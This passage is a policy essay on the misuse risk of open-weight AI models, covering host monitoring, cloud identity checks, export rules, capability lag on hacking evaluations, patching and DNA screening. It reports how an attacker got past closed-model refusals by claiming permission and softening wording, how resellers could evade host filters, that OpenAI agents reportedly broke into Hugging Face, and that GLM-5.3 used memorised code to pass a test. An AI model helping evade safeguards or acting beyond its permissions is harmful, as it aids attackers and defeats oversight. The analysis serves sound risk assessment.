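AWS offers open models through its Bedrock service. *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced Kimi K2.5, GLM 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 in February, and GLM 5 followed in March. AWS's page *GLM 5* lists the company's filtering tool, Guardrails, as a feature customers can use with the model. AWS also runs its own abuse detection. In April 2026, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described automated classifiers that might check any outside developer's model, including fine-tuned versions. AWS used the classifiers' scores to look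 for repeated violations, but did not store requests or answers or let staff read them.

By October, AWS had started to store some traffic for up to 30 days. It stored everything customers sent to Claude Fable 5 and its successor 5.1, except for some businesses that were temporarily exempt, and stored requests to OpenAI's closed models if a classifier flagged them. It explicitly exempted OpenAI's gpt-oss models and listed no such storage for GLM or Kimi. AWS can still suspend customers who break its rules, but it has less evidence to act on when they use one of these open models.

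Other hosts keep even less. By default, Fireworks AI holds a request only in temporary memory while processing it. Together AI, which also hosts Kimi and GLM models, prohibits criminal use and reserves the right to monitor and suspend customers, but lets them choose to have nothing stored. A host without records can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but it can't check past conversations after discovering a new kind of attack, and it has little chance of recognising a plan split into dozens of harmless-looking questions. A host can reduce this problem by keeping only classifier scores, as AWS did in April, but a request that looked harmless at the time would have a low score.

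Closed developers can insist on closer monitoring because hosts need their permission to offer the model. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day storage wherever customers use Fable 5. A company that has published its weights has given up most of this bargaining power, but its licence could still include screening requirements for commercial hosts. These would be easier to enforce than most restrictions on use, because a company advertising access to a model is much easier to find than someone running it at home.

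### How much use passes through hosts

Microsoft reported in March 2026 that Fireworks, one such host, was processing more than 13 trillion tokens a day and about 180,000 requests a second. At that rate, it would receive about 15.6 billion requests a day. If its filters refused 0.05 per cent of them, as Anthropic's newest system does, nearly 8 million refusals a day would need review. People could read only a tiny sample of these, so software would have to do almost all the searching for patterns.

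Open-weight models account for much of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different hosts. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) puts their share at 69.1 per cent of the tokens from models that could be classified. *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, NeuronFeed's summary of a Mozilla report, puts it at about a third in late 2025. But developers use OpenRouter because it makes switching between models easy, so its customers may not be typical. Although the figures show that people who use hosts increasingly choose open models, they cover only hosted use, so they don't measure what share of people who use open models go through a host.

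Private use leaves no comparable record, and download counts are a poor substitute, because one download may come from a hobbyist who tries the model once and another from a company that runs it all day. By early September, people had downloaded the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash almost five times as often as the full GLM-5.3. This is consistent with large models being too demanding for most people to run, although automated downloads and other differences between the models could also affect the counts.

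The hardware requirements give a better idea of who could run each model privately. The memory needed is roughly

memory in gigabytes = weights in billions × (bits per weight ÷ 8) × 1.2

The factor of 1.2 comes from Solaiman and colleagues, who estimate that running a model takes about 20 per cent more memory than storing its weights. Very long inputs increase this further. The table converts memory into H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. It uses the price of $32,000 per chip that Solaiman and colleagues gave in early 2025, and the earlier rental price of $2 an hour.

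| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory | H200 chips | Price of chips | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 8 billion | 4 | 5 GB | None | – | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 8 | 904 GB | 7 | $224,000 | $14 |
| GLM-5.3, compressed | 753 billion | 4 | 452 GB | 4 | $128,000 | $8 |
| Kimi K2.6, compressed | 1 trillion | 4 | 600 GB | 5 | $160,000 | $10 |
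| Kimi K3, compressed | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,680 GB | 12 | $384,000 | $24 |

The small model runs on a personal computer, without a host or cloud company. Few individuals could buy the hardware for the other models, but many companies and some criminal groups could. Renting the chips for Kimi K3 would cost $576 a day, which deters casual misuse more than misuse by an organised gang.

Compression makes private use easier. Storing GLM-5.3's weights at 4 bits instead of 8 cuts the number of chips needed to run it from seven to four, though this kind of compression usually loses some accuracy. Developers sometimes compress the weights themselves before release. Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K2-Thinking* describes a Kimi model that comes with 4-bit weights, which reduce its memory use without making its answers worse. As chips get cheaper, more people will also be able to afford the hardware to run today's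 large models, and a host's filters will then cover a smaller share of those models' users.

### Checking who rents the chips

Someone who can't afford a dozen H200s can rent them from a cloud company and run the model there. Unlike a company such as Fireworks, the cloud company normally does not read what passes through the model, but it knows who is paying and how many chips they are using. It could still turn away a customer who gives a false name, and help the police find one who has committed a crime.

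In 2024, the US government considered requiring such checks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), the proposal would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report some who trained large AI models. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted. The proposed reporting rules covered training new models, so someone who only ran an existing one would not have triggered them.

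A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts access to chips in data centres. According to BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the rule is meant to stop people from using remote computing to avoid limits on shipping American chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips going into data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies whose parent is based there.

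The rule applies above 12 million units of processing performance. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 of these chips, enough to run 63 copies of Kimi K3. The rule may make it harder for a Chinese company to train a leading model, but someone who rents 12 chips to misuse an existing model is far below the limit. To reach such people, a government would have to require identity checks for ordinary rentals, which would also affect universities, small firms and hobbyists.

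MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that governments could do much more through the companies that host models. He says wrongdoers would have to get a banned model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban could reach all of these companies. The model would then be about as hard for ordinary users to reach as other illegal goods and services on the dark web. He thinks the real gap is data centres and customers outside American jurisdiction, and he proposes closing it by cooperating with other countries, especially China.

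His argument is strongest for very large models, which few people can run without a data centre. It does not work for a model that fits on a laptop, since the laptop's owner can copy the file from someone else and never deal with a cloud company. It also does not cover people who already have both the file and the chips. International cooperation would also need to include almost every country with suitable data centres. A single country that accepted customers without checking them could serve people all over the world, because requests cross oceans in a fraction of a second.

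Illicit resale is another way around the checks. A customer with a respectable company name could rent chips, install a model without refusals and sell access to strangers. The cloud company would have verified only the reseller. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicts a criminal market of this kind, similar to those for malware and stolen passwords. Resale would spread the cost of the hardware over many customers and let people with no technical skill use a large model without an honest host's filters.

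Saxe also argues that providers' records had discouraged attackers from using closed models more than refusals had. Even if attackers used false names and got a model to help, the provider could later discover their methods and targets. He thinks GLM-5.2 removed this deterrent because an attacker can run it privately on eight H200s. He bases this on his knowledge of attackers' behaviour rather than measurements, but it would explain why an attacker might pay for private hardware when a hosted model was cheaper and just as likely to help.

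Honest customers with sensitive data have reason to avoid monitoring too. If a government required every host to store every conversation, more of these customers would buy their own hardware, and the stored conversations would attract thieves. Identity checks on people who rent chips raise fewer privacy problems, since the cloud company doesn't have to read anything, but they reveal much less about misuse.

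### Whom monitoring reaches

How much misuse a group of monitored hosts can prevent depends on what would-be misusers do after a host blocks them. Let *h* be the share of would-be misusers who start with a monitored host, *d* the share of those whom the host stops, and *m* the share of those it stops who then succeed elsewhere. If all of them are equally dangerous, the share of misuse prevented is

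*h* × *d* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose that 60 per cent of would-be misusers start with a monitored host, the host stops 95 per cent of them, and half of those stopped (*m*) move successfully to an unmonitored copy. Monitoring then prevents 28.5 per cent of the misuse. Classifiers that stop 99 per cent would raise this only to 29.7 per cent. With the original classifiers, the share rises to about 43 per cent if fewer people can find another copy and *m* falls to a quarter. These numbers are invented, but once screening is good, a government would probably gain more by getting other hosts to adopt it than by demanding better classifiers.

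For a closed model, *m* is close to zero as long as no other model can do the same job, because the only copies are on servers that the developer controls or supervises. For an open-weight model, *m* depends on the person and the size of the model. A teenager who asks a hosted chatbot for help with a weapon may give up after a refusal. A fraudster who cannot set up a server may also give up, unless someone is selling access to one. Monitoring also protects users who never meant harm.

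The 20 extortionists in the invented hospital case already have the file. If their model is as large as Kimi K3, they need a dozen data-centre chips. A cloud company that checks its customers might refuse to rent to them or later identify them to the police, but they could still try a reseller or a company abroad. If the model fits on a laptop, they don't need a host.

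## How long a released model stays dangerous

The fifth premise of the argument against repair is that a dangerous capability stays harmful long enough to matter. Whether it does depends largely on what happens outside the model. In the invented hospital case, the 20 extortionists can keep the March file for as long as they like, but hospitals can fix the weaknesses it exploits.

### Marginal risk over time

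Marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what other tools already allow, can change from month to month. For month *t*, it is

*M*(*t*) = *H*₁(*t*) − *H*₀(*t*)

*H*₁ is the expected harm with the model in circulation, and *H*₀ is the expected harm had nobody released it, with everything else the same. The total harm from the release is the sum of *M* over all the months that follow. *H*₁ and *H*₀ can both change while the weights stay the same, as these invented figures for the hospitals show.

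| Situation | Break-ins a month with the model | Break-ins a month without it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Hospitals fix half of their weaknesses | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Another developer releases an equally capable model | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Attackers learn to use the first model better | 50 | 10 | 40 |

When a second model appears, the marginal risk of the first falls to zero, but the hospitals suffer as many break-ins as before. Each developer could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not prevent any break-ins, even though the two models together account for 20 a month.

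A released model can become more dangerous as people learn to use it better. In June 2026, Uren reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that security researchers were getting better at finding flaws with open-weight models, even ones less capable than the newest closed models. Criminals can learn to do the same, and new training methods can improve models that have already been released.

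### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators estimate how far open models trail closed ones by testing an open model, finding out when closed models first did about as well, and counting the months between. The UK AI Security Institute published its first such estimate for hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

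The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tests of particular skills such as cryptography, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

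The US evaluator CAISI (2026) also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, but level overall with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in September CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models in hacking. A month later, the research group Epoch AI put the same model six to seven months behind (*Open-weight models*).

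| Evaluator | Open model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking overall | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All abilities | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking overall | About 4 months |
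| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking overall | 6–7 months |

Some of the spread reflects real differences between tasks. A model can have a skill and still fail at a job with dozens of steps. AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or long-term planning.

The method of scoring matters as well. CAISI and Epoch each combine results from many tasks into a single scale. On CAISI's scale, the odds that a model solves a task change with its score as follows:

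ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has a 91 per cent chance. The lag is the time since closed models reached the open model's score, so a small error in that score can change the lag by months. In May, Epoch found that open models were four months, or eight points, behind on its index of general ability, so an error of two points would change the lag by a month. Two evaluators using different tasks could easily disagree by two or three months about GLM-5.3's lag without either making a mistake.

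They may also count from different dates. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is much better at attacking software than its predecessors, but gave access only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 also has two possible dates, its launch and the release of its weights two weeks later.

### What a lag of four months means

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. They have a few months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no enforceable safeguards. AISI declined to predict whether open models would match the jump in ability it saw in April. On one test, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it within months. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on known flaws in Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference is small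 enough to be chance.

The change was abrupt. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July 2026, used the same 41 Chrome flaws. Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of them, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. Different teams ran the two sets of tests, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But anyone who planned around Kimi K3's result would have had about a month before GLM-5.3's weights appeared.

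A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. If closed models start to improve twice as fast, the same gap in ability amounts to half as many months. A shorter lag can mean that open models are catching up, or only that open and closed models are both improving faster. The abilities of the best downloadable model matter more to the hospitals than how long ago a closed model had them.

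Test scores are also an imperfect guide to real attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a planted route to the goal, and the test did not penalise models for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access, but this does not show that it could break into a bank.

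*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that the researchers examined. A model that has memorised the original program can look for what has changed, but this does not help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Such tests may therefore overstate how well a model finds previously unknown flaws. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models.

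GLM-5.3 nevertheless completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open-weight model. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's tests, a human expert got the model to find several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combine them into a working attack. This took less than an hour of the expert's attention over a day. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

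The lag also doesn't account for price. AISI estimated that a long attack on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model. An attacker may achieve more with a slightly weaker model if the same budget buys almost twice as many attempts.

### A month without a known disaster

AISI writes that publishing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Anthropic assesses that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors, though Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can benefit from the same capabilities.

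Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, challenged the alarm on 6 October 2026 in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. According to Blanco, Lambert accepts that GLM-5.3 has crossed the ability threshold people associated with Mythos. But more than a month after the weights came out, he saw little public evidence that anything had changed. He concludes that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos, the world would probably have coped, with more incidents but no sudden jump in harm. He also points out that public reports link most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models.

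This was a stronger position than he had taken in the spring. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had called a Mythos-level open model a "more nuanced" case than earlier scares, because the danger to computer systems was less hypothetical than the biological risks people had feared from GPT-4.

How much a quiet month proves depends on whether anyone would have traced an attack to the model. Let *p* be the probability, before hearing any news, that criminals used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack that month, and *a* the chance that investigators would have publicly identified the model by then. After a month with no such report, the probability should be

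*p* × (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *a*)

A starting probability of 50 per cent falls to 9 per cent if investigators would have identified the model nine times in ten, but only to 44 per cent if they would have identified it one time in five.

The lower rate seems more realistic. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without any. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that Hugging Face found out five days later, when OpenAI published the answer. A ransomware gang would not have disclosed which model it used. Closed developers also log how people use their models and publish reports on misuse, so attacks with closed models are more likely to become known than attacks with open ones.

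Lambert's evidence is stronger against predictions of an immediate catastrophe than against predictions of a gradual rise in ordinary crime. If GLM-5.3 had allowed criminals to shut down hospitals across a country, people would have noticed even if nobody had identified the model. A gradual rise in crime might take a year to show up in statistics. Lambert says that he has much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer will take years. Later findings such as Irregular's came from controlled tests, so they are weak evidence of what criminals have done with the model.

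One well-documented case supports part of each side's argument. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, although he had little skill and left his own CV on a server he used for the attacks. He told the models he had permission to do the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past those by using milder wording. Both models were closed, as Lambert would expect. But Uren thinks the man could now get as much help from Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a user's own machine.

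The case matters for marginal risk. If closed models already help a clumsy attacker who lies to them, an open model of the same ability adds less risk than its lack of safeguards would suggest. It still adds some, because the developer of a closed model can close the attacker's account if it discovers the deception.

### When the defender needs the same help

Safeguards can hinder defenders, as they did when Hugging Face's security team investigated the July break-in. According to OpenMined, the team sent leading closed models logs full of attack code and malicious commands, which the providers' safeguards are meant to block. The models refused, so the team analysed the logs with GLM-5.2 instead.

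Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credits GLM-5.2 with containing the attack. According to OpenMined, the team had already contained it. If so, the refusals slowed the investigation but did not leave the intruder inside. The same delay could have done much more harm to a victim still trying to find the intruder.

The essay *when guardrails go wrong* presents the incident as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. The incident shows that one defender needed a model that would not refuse, and that a model some months behind the best was good enough. It cannot show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Successful repair would also have had a drawback, because if Z.ai had somehow removed the hacking knowledge from every copy of GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have had to look for another model.

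To reduce this problem, OpenMined suggests giving a narrow exception to a victim, such as Hugging Face, that can prove the logs come from its own systems. OpenMined develops technology for this kind of controlled access, so it stands to benefit from the idea, but Anthropic gives trusted partners separate access on similar reasoning. Such schemes work best for organisations that enrol before they are attacked, which a small clinic is unlikely to have done.

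### Fixing the software

Uren thinks keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He wants them to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing government and company systems. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) similarly warns that focusing on controlling models may divert money and political attention from defence.

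They are largely right about weights that are already public, since few other remedies remain. Before release, control and defence can support each other. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks of early access to GLM-5.3. Two weeks may be enough to find a serious flaw, but it is a short time in which to fix it, test the fix and get millions of people to install it.

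After release, any defender can run the model on their own software and look for the flaws that an attacker would find. A software company that fixes one protects every customer who installs the update. How far this reduces the danger depends on how fast companies fix old flaws and create new ones. Suppose that a model can find *F* flaws in the software people use, that each month they remove a share *p* of them, and that new code adds *n* more:

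flaws next month = (1 − *p*) × *F* + *n*

The number of flaws eventually settles at *n* ÷ *p*. In an invented example with 10,000 flaws at the start, 20 per cent removed each month (*p*) and 200 added (*n*), about 3,400 remain after six months and 1,600 after a year, and the number levels off at 1,000. The unchanged model eventually loses nine-tenths of its targets, but never all of them. If AI also helps programmers check new code before they publish it, *n* falls too.

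A fix protects only people who have installed it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI tested this in October with Firefox, whose developers publish code changes before users receive the update. For six releases, GLM-5.3 used such changes to build attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. In one of Anthropic's tests, an attack based on a publicly known flaw cost $20.40, according to Blanco. At those prices, criminals can afford to exploit flaws they would once have ignored, and companies have less time to deliver each update.

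Large companies can install updates within hours, but hospitals often can't because they have to check that an update won't disrupt patient care. Some also own scanners whose makers no longer update the software. Hospitals can still separate such machines from the rest of the network and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. These measures would protect them against the 20 extortionists, whichever model the gang used. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic protections like these and in defences that use AI. Many open-source projects can't afford either, and in June OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, a programme to help them.

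### Biology has no quick patch

AISI cautions that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other fields, so models' biological abilities need to be measured separately. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks too. It refused none of the biology tasks that could serve either research or harm. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models CAISI compared it with.

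Knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen may stay dangerous for many years after a model's release, whereas an attack on a particular version of a browser can become useless within weeks. A software company can write a fix in a day and send it to every customer, but defending people against a new pathogen means developing, testing, manufacturing and delivering a vaccine or treatment. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Western regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. That was exceptionally fast, and most of the world's population waited longer for a dose.

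A quiet period is also much weaker evidence in biology than in cybersecurity. Hackers attack companies every day, so a more capable tool should eventually affect the attack statistics. But if a model raised the expected rate of serious biological attacks from one in 50 years to one in ten, the chance of a year with no attack would fall only from 98 to 90 per cent. We would learn almost nothing from a quiet year about whether the model had made the world more dangerous. Lambert's argument about GLM-5.3 therefore does not automatically apply to a model with dangerous biological knowledge.

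In biology, defenders can also intervene at a physical step. Someone who has instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may have to order DNA from a company that makes it. Before shipping the DNA, the company can compare its sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and have an expert review anything suspicious. These checks work equally well whether the person used a copy of the original model or a repaired version.

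Screening DNA orders protects only where suppliers do it. A customer turned away by one company may find another that does not check, and laboratories with their own DNA-making machines may not need to order. Screening software can also miss a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on its list. Governments can require checks from every supplier and machine maker and pay for better software, but they would need other countries to do the same. Unlike the hospitals, governments could not count on learning from a series of smaller attacks first.
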